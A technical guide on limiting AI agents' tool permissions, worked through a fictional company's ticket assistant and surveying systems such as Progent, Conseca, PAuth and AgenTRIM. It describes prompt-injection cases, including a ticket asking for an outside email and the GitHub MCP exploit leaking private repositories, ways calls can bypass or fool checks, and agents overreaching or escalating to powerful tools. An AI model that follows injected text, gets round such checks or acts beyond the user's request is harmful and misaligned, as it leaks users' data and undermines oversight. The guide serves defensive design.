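Acme could check a call in the agent runtime (the program that runs the model), in a gateway between agents and many tools, in the MCP server, or in the service itself.

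| Enforcement point | Information available | How an action can avoid the check | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | The conversation and every tool call, including calls to built-in tools | Another program uses the same account, or a command acts on its own after the agent starts it | The product's vendor, and whoever edits its settings |
| Gateway | The tool's name, its arguments, and the identities of the agent and user | The agent uses a built-in tool or connects directly to the service | Usually the company's security or platform team |
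| MCP server | The arguments of its own tools, and anything it can look up in the service | A different tool reaches the same service | The server's developer |
| Service | The account, its permissions and the current state of each record | The agent reads a copy stored elsewhere or uses an account with more access | The vendor, while the customer's administrator sets permissions |

A runtime's rules usually cover only one product. OpenAI warns that the controls on custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern its coding agent, Codex, when people use it from the command line or a code editor. Within ChatGPT, an administrator's settings for when to ask before using an app apply to conversations, while workspace agents follow the settings their builders chose. A company that limits a tool in one place therefore has to limit it separately in the others.

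A gateway can apply one set of rules to many agents, but only to calls that pass through it. The surest way to force calls through the gateway is to keep the real credentials there. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for Claude Code on the web, a version of its coding agent that runs on Anthropic's machines. Inside the sandbox, git, the program that handles code changes, holds only a limited credential. A proxy checks that credential and the operation, for example by confirming that git is sending changes to the configured branch. It then attaches the token that GitHub accepts. If the agent got around the proxy, it would reach GitHub without that token.

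Claude Tag's Agent Proxy likewise attaches credentials to requests that match a rule, and blocks requests that match neither a rule nor an allow-list.

An MCP server can look up facts that a call's arguments leave out, which a gateway often can't do. For example, a call to open ticket 4312 doesn't include the ticket's project, but Acme's connector can look it up in the ticket system. OpenAI tells developers to validate every input on the server, even if the model supplied it. The server should check each call even if the runtime already does, because another client might connect to it later.

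Limits enforced by the service are the hardest to bypass, but the service usually has the least information about the task. Acme should therefore enforce each limit as close to the service as possible, at a point where the information needed to apply it is still available. The ticket account can enforce the project limit inside the ticket system. The connector has to enforce the channel and domain limits, because Slack's and Gmail's permissions cannot express them. A limit that depends on what the user asked for belongs in the runtime, or in a gateway that receives the user's request along with the tool call.

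### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for tool calls that works with many kinds of agent. Developers can build it into the runtime, where it also checks built-in tools. Users can instead run it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't check built-in tools.

A Progent rule specifies a tool, conditions on its arguments, whether to allow or forbid the call, and a fallback for a refused call. Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only when the recipient is alice.

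When the agent makes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules that cover the named tool.
2. It puts the rules that forbid ahead of the rules that allow.
3. It inserts the call's arguments into each rule's conditions, and stops at the first rule whose conditions all hold.
4. If that rule allows the call, the tool runs. If it forbids the call, Progent runs the rule's fallback.
5. If no rule matches, Progent refuses the call.

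The fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do, or return an error message to the model. Forbidding rules are checked first, so a mistake in an allowing rule can't override them. Claude Code similarly checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

The five steps run without a language model, but a language model can write the rules for each task, as one did in Shi and colleagues' main tests.

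They tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. GPT-4o acted as the agent and wrote the rules:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Rules written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Rules updated during the task, with every update accepted automatically | 1.0% |
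| Rules updated during the task, with a person reviewing the first set and every expansion | 0% |

With Progent, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. A defence that only removed unneeded tools stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work. It had to remove a tool entirely or leave it fully open, while Progent could keep the email tool and restrict its recipients. This is fairly good evidence for checking arguments as well as tool names.

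Progent also helped models that were already more resistant to injection. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without it and 0.5% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced the rate to zero.

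The AgentDojo figures leave out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope, because the agent makes only calls that the task permits. Progent also can't stop an attack that changes only what the agent tells the user.

#### When the rules are wrong

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. If a rule names the wrong domain, Progent will still enforce it as written.

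The same paper warns that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the rules when Progent updates them. The current version of Progent therefore compares the old and new rules mathematically and requires approval for any update that would permit a new call. But the setup that achieved 1.0% approved every such update automatically, so that result came from the rules the model wrote, not from the approval step.

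Progent also lets an organisation put a fixed set of rules above those written for each task. Shi and colleagues state that the combination can never allow a call that the fixed rules don't allow, but their published procedure is certain to block only the calls that a fixed rule explicitly forbids. When no fixed rule matches a call, the procedure passes it to the task's rules, which may allow it.

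Suppose Acme's only fixed rule is "allow email to acme.example". An email to an outside recipient doesn't match that rule, so a rule written for one task could still allow it. A fixed rule of "forbid email if any recipient is outside acme.example" would block the email even if a task rule allowed it. Acme should write its outer limits as prohibitions wherever a second set of rules can add permissions.

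### General policy languages

A company can write its limits on tool calls in a general language for access rules, rather than one made for agents. AWS's gateway for agents checks every call against rules written in one such language, Cedar. Like Progent, Cedar refuses a call unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it.

Cedar's conditions can refer to the user's identity and the time of day as well as to the tool's arguments. AWS gives the example of a clinician who may reschedule appointments only for their own patients. The rule format that Shi and colleagues define for Progent covers only the tool and its arguments, so a rule for this case would need the clinician's identity to be passed as an argument. However, Progent's rules include the fallback, and Progent can check whether an update would widen the agent's access.

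Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages, including Cedar, don't suit the changing behaviour of agents. Their argument is reasonable for rules that change at every step of a task, but much weaker for limits like Acme's, which should stay the same for months. A company whose staff already know Cedar has good reason to use it for such limits. A team with four tools and one connector could write the same checks in a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

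### Acme's limits as rules

Acme's team writes its rules in plain words first, so that people who don't program can review them. The connector then applies them in code:

| Rule | Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbid | Send email | Any recipient's domain differs from acme.example |
| 2 | Forbid | Post message | The channel's ID differs from #checkout's |
| 3 | Allow | Search tickets | The connector has set the project to Checkout |
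| 4 | Allow | Open ticket | The ticket is in Checkout now |
| 5 | Allow | Post message | The channel's ID is #checkout's |
| 6 | Allow | Send email | The staff directory lists every recipient as a person |
| Default | Forbid | Any tool | No rule above matches |

Rule 2 matters if a colleague later adds a rule that allows posts to any channel with "checkout" in its name. The default already refuses posts to other channels, but the new rule would override it and let the assistant post in #checkout-partners. Because of rule 2, the connector would keep refusing those posts until the colleague deliberately changed the limit.

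Suppose a team member asks the assistant to email Dana a summary of the open payment bugs, and it does. One of the tickets it read also contains a request to send a copy to help@payfix.example, and the assistant writes a second tool call to email that address.

| Step | Email to Dana | Email to help@payfix.example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | The email tool is on the assistant's list, so the call continues | The same |
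| Connector, rule 1 | The domain is acme.example, so the rule doesn't match | The domain differs, so the connector refuses the call |
| Connector, rule 6 | Dana is in the staff directory, so the connector allows the call | Not reached |
| Mail service | The account may send mail, so the service delivers it | Not reached, though the service would have delivered it |

Only the connector's rule keeps the summary from reaching the ticket's author. The runtime allows the second call because the assistant is supposed to have an email tool, and the mail service would accept it because the account is supposed to send mail. If the mail service can restrict which domains the assistant's mailbox sends to, that would add a second barrier.

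### Shells, code and browsers

Acme's rules work because each tool does one thing and has labelled arguments. A shell tool accepts any command the computer can run, so its name and format give a rule very little to check.

Claude Code lets users write rules for its shell tool, Bash. In an example from UT Austin course slides, one rule lets the agent run "git status" without asking, and another blocks any command that begins with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights. A third stops Claude's file-reading tool from opening the folder that holds the user's login keys. But these rules do not control what a command does after it starts. If the agent writes a Python script and runs it, the rule can check the text "python tidy.py", but not which files the script will open or where it will send them.

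A list of dangerous commands to block would never be complete, because a program can copy a file, encode it or send it over the network in too many ways to list. A code tool has the same problem, since its single argument is a whole program.

#### Limits below the tool

The operating system can restrict a program regardless of how the agent started it. According to the University of Vermont's guide, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers Bash commands and every program they start, and the system's kernel enforces it. Claude's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so a user who wants to protect a folder needs both a sandbox restriction for commands and a deny rule for the reading tool. The sandbox is unavailable on native Windows.

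Some commands can't run in the sandbox, for example because they need a website that isn't on its list of allowed sites. Claude Code sends these commands through its ordinary permission rules, even in the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking, so a person may still approve them. An administrator who wants a firm boundary can turn off the setting that lets commands run outside the sandbox after they fail inside it. Another setting makes Claude Code stop with an error if the sandbox is missing.

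Network limits cover what a program sends. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, passes outgoing connections through a proxy that identifies the program making each one. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to scope per-tool permissions for AI agents* (2026) gives an example in which pip, which installs Python packages, may reach the package site pypi.org and GitHub's command-line program may reach GitHub, but neither may contact the other's site. In NVIDIA's documentation, a stricter rule lets the download program curl read from GitHub's interface but not write to it. The proxy decrypts each request to tell reads from writes.

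These limits would stop many attacks that a rule on the shell tool would miss. If a malicious file led the agent to try to send data to an unlisted site, the proxy would refuse the connection no matter how the agent wrote the command.

Rules that allow specific programs to reach specific sites still leave gaps. If Python can reach a site, so can every Python script the agent writes. A site may also host both trusted and untrusted recipients. An agent that can write to GitHub might publish a company's code in a public repository, and the proxy would allow it because an approved program was contacting an approved site. Preventing this requires a check on the operation itself, like the branch check in Anthropic's git proxy.

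#### Browsers

A browser agent's tools are usually clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same point on the screen might open a ticket, delete it or send it to a customer, depending on the page. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it nonsensical to write rules for individual clicks and keystrokes.

A system called ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends to the website. Deleting a ticket produces a request to delete that ticket, whatever the agent clicked, and a rule can recognise that request. The approach needs the website's developers to explain what its requests mean. A company can do this for its own sites, but may wait a long time for other developers to do it for theirs.

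The Acme assistant needs no shell, code tool or browser to report on tickets. Leaving out all three is safer than any restrictions on them and takes no upkeep. A coding agent needs a shell, so its operator should rely mainly on the sandbox and the network limits, and use rules on command text to catch accidents.

### What to tell the agent after a refusal

After a tool call is refused, the model uses the error message to choose its next step. A vague error such as "email failed" could mean the server is down, the address contains a typo, or Acme doesn't allow the email. The model may then retry a call that can never succeed.

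Progent's default refusal message includes the reason for the refusal and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps when the refused call came from an injected instruction, because the agent can return to the user's task. In Shi and colleagues' example, Progent blocks the agent from forwarding an inbox to an attacker, and the agent then posts the summary the user requested.

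The same advice is risky when the refused call was part of the user's task, such as sending a summary to Acme's payment processor. An agent that follows it might try to send the summary through a calendar invitation or a shared file instead. If those tools lack the same limit on recipients, the summary leaves Acme anyway.

Yang and colleagues found that failed calls made their agents more likely to choose powerful tools, which suggests that this is a real risk. The evidence is indirect, though, because they deliberately used only temporary errors and excluded messages such as "permission denied". The study therefore doesn't show how agents respond to an explicit refusal.

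A good message therefore names the limit as well as the failed call, and gives a next step. Acme's connector returns different messages for different causes:

| Cause | Message to the assistant | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket system is down | "Temporary fault. Repeat this call in one minute. Other tools won't help." | Retry up to three times, then tell the user |
| An address is incomplete | "Each recipient must be one full email address." | Correct the address and try once more |
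| A recipient is outside Acme | "Acme doesn't allow ticket content to go to payfix.example by any tool. Tell the user." | Stop, and explain the limit |
| A ticket is in another project | "No such ticket is available." | Tell the user |

The last message is vague on purpose. If the connector returned different errors for forbidden and nonexistent tickets, someone could use the assistant to find out which ticket numbers the security team was using.

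The assistant may ignore the advice in the right-hand column, because an error message is only another instruction to the model, so the connector has to enforce the retry limits itself. After three refusals in one task, it blocks all further emails and posts until a person looks at the request. This stops the assistant from trying one address after another, whether it is following an injected instruction or has misunderstood the task.

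People also need to know when a call is refused and which program refused it. In *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a forum post, a developer describes calls that failed before they reached the developer's MCP server, so the server's log had no entry for them. The error didn't give a usable reason either. The developer tried different file names to find the cause and could only guess that OpenAI's checks had wrongly blocked the calls.

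Acme can avoid some of this guesswork because its connector records each refused call, the rule that matched and the person who made the request. The connector also includes a reference number in the error message. If the assistant tells a colleague that it could not send a summary, the colleague can give the team that number. If a failed call has no number, the connector didn't refuse it, so the team should look at the runtime or the service instead.

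## Fitting permissions to the task and asking the user

Acme's rules let its assistant email anyone in the staff directory. Only some tasks need that access, but the assistant has it during every task.

A fixed scope has to cover every task the agent might get, so it is wider than most of them need, and it gets wider as the tasks become more varied. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can open. Summarising one repository's open issues takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would be safer, but the assistant couldn't use it to fix a failing build, which might be the next task.

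### Narrowing by role, task, step and time

| Permissions depend on | Example at Acme | What stays too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Interns can ask questions, and team leads can also have the assistant send email | Everything else the role allows |
| Task | A question about a ticket's age gives no access to email | Steps of the task that don't need the permission |
| Step | The email tool becomes available once the summary is ready | The tool's arguments, unless another rule limits them |
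| Time | Permission to send expires after 15 minutes | Anything the agent does in those 15 minutes |

Roles are the easiest to manage, since most companies already have them, but a team lead's role covers many tasks. Limits for each task or step fit more closely, but somebody or something has to decide what each task or step needs, and every decision can wrongly block something necessary. Expiring credentials stop a permission from outlasting the task, but they don't make it narrower.

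Acme can get much of the benefit with little effort by giving the assistant two commands, "ask" and "send". When a team member uses "ask", the runtime withholds the email and posting tools. A malicious ticket can't switch the command, because the runtime accepts commands only from the user. This design works because Acme's assistant handles only a few kinds of task. Researchers have proposed more elaborate designs for agents whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

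### Deriving permissions from the request

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that rules written in advance can't account for every purpose. Deleting emails is fine when the user wants to clear out junk, for example, but not when the user only wants a summary. Their system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request:

1. A language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and some "trusted context". This is information that the developer thinks attackers can't alter, such as the user's name and known email addresses.
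2. The model writes a rule for each operation. The rule states whether the task may use the operation, which arguments are acceptable, and why.
3. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. If it refuses one, it gives the agent the reason.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deletion and allows emails from Alice to the work domain if the subject contains "urgent". According to the policy's explanation, the recipient must be in the work email list, but the rule accepts any address at that domain. Someone who approved the policy after reading only the explanation would allow more than they realised. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to catch such mismatches.

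Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 invented office tasks and ran each five times. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade every change, since every task required a change. They didn't test a sensible fixed policy like Acme's, so the results don't show whether Conseca would beat one.

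The security test used a planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had told the agent to carry out the instructions in urgent emails. Because the test used only one planted email, it shows that the idea can work but not how often it would fail.

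#### Checking exact values with PAuth

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter system called PAuth, in which each service independently determines which calls a request implies. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is above $1,000.

1. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it.
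2. A model at each bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the calls that the bank should expect, along with their conditions.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
4. Chase checks the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000 and computes 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. It accepts a payment of exactly $300 to the Citi account. If the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user.

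A fixed rule could cap the payment, but it couldn't require the right amount, because nobody knows that amount until Citi replies.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify. Some of these calls changed an amount or recipient, and others used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question to the user. All 100 did after the researchers clarified the wording of the other 29, for example by replacing "the necessary channels" with the channels' names.

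Real users won't always write so precisely. PAuth lets the agent fill in missing details and ask the user to confirm the new wording. If the agent takes an address from a file that an attacker has edited, only the user can stop the attack, by noticing that the address is wrong. Sharma and colleagues list careful review of every task among PAuth's trust assumptions.

PAuth also suits payments better than writing. It treats text that a model composes as unpredictable, and no actual value can match an unpredictable one, so PAuth as described would probably ask for approval every time Acme's assistant emailed Dana a summary. Each participating service has to run a model and receive the user's whole request, including parts meant for other services. An organisation can run a proxy that does the checking for a service that hasn't adopted PAuth, but then the protection depends entirely on the proxy.

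### Filtering tools at each step

AgenTRIM decides which tools to make available each time the agent proposes a set of calls. According to Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, it first examines the agent's code and runs the agent to find out which tools it really has. It then labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. During a task it applies this rule:

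| The agent proposes | AgenTRIM makes available |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Just the proposed tools, and a model must approve each call |
| Both | All low-risk tools, so the agent has to propose the others again later |

The filter doesn't stop an injected agent that proposes only the email tool, because AgenTRIM then makes that tool available, so the model that approves calls has to reject the call. That model sees a short summary of the task's progress and none of the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't influence it directly. But AgenTRIM builds the summary partly from what the tools returned, so a malicious ticket could influence the summary with a line such as "the user still needs a copy sent to payfix.example".

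The default labels also understate the risk of tools that open web addresses, which can leak data without changing anything. Operators can change the labels and should mark any tool that contacts outside sites as high-risk.

The researchers tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions containing attacks. Fewer attacks succeeded than with any of the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. They also report better results than Progent and several other systems, but they took the figures for those systems from the systems' own papers, so differences in the test setups may account for part of the gap.

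### Lending permissions for a limited time

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request temporary additions within limits its owner has set. A separate program issues the additional permissions and takes them back when they expire. Some permissions and combinations of permissions remain forbidden whatever the agent requests.

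Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination.

In the worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build. Read access uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because write access also doubles s. The agent reads for six minutes, adds write access for six more and then returns both permissions. The second request raises the combined rate to 14, so the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

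If the budget runs out, the agent loses all the access it has borrowed. In a simulated attack, an injected agent gained access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out, but the ban on combinations stopped it from publishing their contents. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but that a leak takes only seconds. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design and haven't tested a working version.

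#### Do models respond to the cost?

The proposal assumes that models will choose cheaper permissions if they can see the price. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simple version of this idea. They used the 544 scenarios from Yang and colleagues' study, in which modest tools fail once and then work. They added a label such as "write, cost 3/10" to each tool's description, but didn't enforce anything. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most:

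| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying every modest one | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| No additional information | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the problem. The model tried each less powerful tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful one. The instruction helped more because it also told the model to retry.

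Labels showing a tool's response time didn't reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models tested, so the benefit came from the information about privilege. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, completed 45.2% of tasks with cost labels, down from 82.0%, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Labels are easy to add and worth using if a test shows they don't disrupt the agent's work, but they can't replace an enforced limit. The study used fixed labels, so it doesn't show how models would respond to changing prices and a real budget.

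### Combining roles, tasks and company policy

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan's paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, combines three sources of permissions. The employee's role sets a ceiling, a classifier estimates what the task requires, and company policy forbids certain combinations. The system can also run without blocking anything and record requests that don't seem to fit the task, so a company could find likely false denials before it turns enforcement on.

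Noyan created 600 artificial workplace requests and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed, from a list of 15. Revising the requests and the company policy together reduced conflicts with the ceilings from 46 to 3. This shows that the requests and policy became more consistent, but not that the ceilings are safe or that the classifier works. Noyan says the result doesn't prove the architecture's performance.

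### Can a model write the rules safely?

Several of these designs let a language model decide what another model may do. As with Progent, the code enforces the rules even when they are bad. Supporters reply that the model writing the rules sees only trusted input, and that a fixed limit on the permissions it can grant limits its mistakes.

Restricting the input helps, but somebody has to decide what to trust. Conseca's prototype trusts file names and email addresses, but an outsider may be able to choose both, for example by naming an attachment. A user might also paste an outsider's text, such as a customer's complaint, into the request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that an agent under an attacker's control could predict the policy and combine actions that each look harmless.

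Hiding untrusted text from the policy writer also makes its rules less accurate. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, Conseca's policy writer can't read the email, so it has to guess what to allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian consider this a fundamental limit of their design.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes in PAuth would nearly always cause an extra question instead of a breach, because a random error is very unlikely to produce the account number an attacker wants. This is convincing for random errors, but less so for misunderstandings. If the agent and the bank's model both match "refund my friend" to the wrong transaction, the wrong payment will pass the check. Conseca's rules are looser, so an error such as allowing a whole domain could easily let an attack through.

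The ceiling is the stronger part of the reply. Suppose Acme let a model write rules for each task but kept its own prohibitions, which those rules couldn't override. At worst, the rules would leave the assistant with the access it has today, and it still couldn't email outsiders. Acme would risk only some extra false denials. A company whose agent can already reach payments and private files gets much less protection from its ceiling, because a bad rule could allow serious damage without exceeding it. In either case, a model can safely narrow permissions, but it shouldn't be able to raise the ceiling.

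### Approval prompts as permissions

An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person at the moment of the call. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings, although not every account or app offers all of them:

| Setting | What runs without a question | Effect on an assistant like Acme's |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing | Asks before it opens a ticket |
| Allow read actions | Reading | Asks before every post and email |
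| Allow low-risk actions | Reading and changes that ChatGPT considers low-risk | Probably asks before sending email |
| Allow all actions | Every supported action | Never asks |

OpenAI says that actions such as sending messages, editing files, changing sharing settings and making purchases may need more review. Having the agent ask the user only before it makes changes is a reasonable default, but it lets the agent read private records and hostile text without asking.

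In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The agents tended either to interrupt users often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control.

#### Do people catch bad requests?

Users of Anthropic's coding agent almost always approve its permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which suggests many people find the prompts tiresome.

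Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

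Anthropic sells the classifier and used these results to justify making it the default. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer on a real project. But the low stakes don't easily explain why they got worse as the session went on, and that decline is the best evidence here for fatigue.

In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

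Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

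People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but 148 of the agent's 245 overreaching actions still went ahead, including 133 that they had personally approved. The group that decided on each action individually blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the overreach, but roughly 40% still got through.

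Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because their session was short and they judged everyday actions instead of shell commands, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Yan's results show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful. For anything that should never happen, a company should write a firm prohibition, because an "ask" rule will sometimes end in approval.

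#### What a useful prompt shows

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can later find out what happened. A prompt can provide most of this in a few lines:

| Part | Too vague | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Use email?" | "Send one email. You can't recall it." |
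| Recipient | "A colleague" | "Dana, dana@acme.example, inside Acme" |
| Data | "Ticket information" | "Titles of six Checkout tickets, no customer details", with the full text below |
| Duration | "Allow" | "This message only" |

Ordinary code should fill in the action and recipient shown in an approval request, taking them directly from the tool call. If the agent writes the explanation, an injected instruction can make a dangerous request sound routine. How long an approval lasts also matters, because a button such as "Always allow" turns one answer into a standing permission. OpenAI says members of managed workspaces don't get that button for the app actions it describes.

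A prompt can also cover a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they are poor solutions rather than unsafe ones, but they evidently read the plans. If an agent makes 22 similar requests in a row, one prompt listing them all makes the pattern easier to notice.

Acme doesn't need a prompt for reading tickets or posting in #checkout, and it refuses outside addresses without asking anyone. A prompt is useful when the assistant is about to email a colleague the user didn't name. For example, if the user asks for a summary for Dana and the assistant addresses it to Lee, the runtime can show the prompt above with Lee's name.

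A team can check whether its permission prompts work by occasionally including a request that people should refuse. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) did this in a user study, where 5 of 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't require.

### Passing permissions to sub-agents

Suppose Acme's assistant is preparing a digest of thirty tickets and starts a sub-agent to summarise ten of them. The sub-agent should get only the permissions that its parent currently holds and that it needs for its part of the work. In this case, it should be able to open only those ten tickets, and only until it returns the summary.

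The limit has to come from a separate credential or a rule in the connector. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-designed chain as one where authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next, but several common arrangements increase it.

**The parent's instruction looks like the user's.** A sub-agent receives its task where a user's request normally goes. If a parent agent compromised by prompt injection tells the sub-agent to delete old tickets, the request looks authorised to a checker that monitors only the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over, because the checker can still see from the original conversation that the user never asked for the deletion. This check can block the handover.

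**A sub-agent may have permissions that its parent lacks.** If Acme's assistant can assign work to a finance agent, the assistant may get figures from files that it can't open itself. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, therefore counts the actions of other agents that an agent can influence as part of its own reach. This overstates what many agents can do, since the finance agent might refuse, but it helps reviewers find connections that a list of each agent's permissions would miss. To prevent the assistant from gaining extra access this way, the finance agent should check what the original user is allowed to see.

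**Each sub-agent gets a new allowance.** If Acme limits every agent to ten emails a day, an assistant that starts five sub-agents with email access could send sixty. The parent and its sub-agents should share one limit, as they share one budget in elastic least privilege.

**A sub-agent's results can contain hostile text.** A sub-agent with no email tool can still read a malicious ticket and copy its instructions into the summary. The parent agent, which can send email, then reads them. When a sub-agent finishes, Anthropic reviews its actions and adds a warning to the results if something looks wrong, but still passes them on. Acme can reduce the risk by having the sub-agent return fixed fields, such as a ticket number, a status and a date. If it returns a free-text summary instead, the parent should treat that summary with the same caution as the original ticket.

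## Stopping leaks made of individually permitted calls

Acme's connector checks each tool call separately, so two calls can each pass every rule but together leak private information. Suppose the team adds a second Slack channel, #releases, where the assistant posts a weekly list of fixes for all 300 employees to read. Ticket 4471 in the Checkout project records that a named customer is under investigation for fraud. Only Dana, Lee and the assistant may open it, the assistant because its account can open everything in Checkout.

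A team member asks the assistant to post the week's highlights in #releases:

| Call | What the connector checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open ticket 4471 | The ticket is in Checkout | Allowed |
| Post a summary in #releases | The channel's ID is on the list | Allowed |

The other 298 employees can now read about the investigation, although nobody attacked the assistant and it broke no rule. The posting rule checks the channel without any information about where the text came from. Acme's email tool has had the same gap from the start, because it accepts any recipient in the staff directory.

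### The GitHub case

In May 2025, two researchers at a security company showed how an outsider can exploit such a gap. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an agent that used GitHub's MCP server through its owner's account. The account had a public repository and several private ones, and gave the agent three useful permissions:

| Permission | What the agent could do | Who was on the other side |
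|---|---|---|
| Read issues in the public repository | Review bug reports | Anyone on GitHub can write one |
| Read the private repositories | Help with the owner's private projects | Only the owner |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Propose a change to its files | Anyone can read it |

The owner asked the agent to look at the public repository's open issues, one of which contained a prompt injection. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a public pull request, including the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers ran the attack on demonstration repositories.

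Claude Desktop, the program that ran the agent, asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow". The company also says GitHub could not have fixed the problem by patching its server, because the server's code worked as intended. A developer may well need all three permissions in one week, but would rarely need them all for one task.

### Forbidding combinations

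Invariant Labs, which sells software for enforcing such rules, proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has read an issue in the public repository, the rule blocks any call to a private one. This would have stopped this attack, but it also stops a developer from using the agent to compare two repositories, even if exactly the same people can read both.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same idea to agents in general. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

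- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

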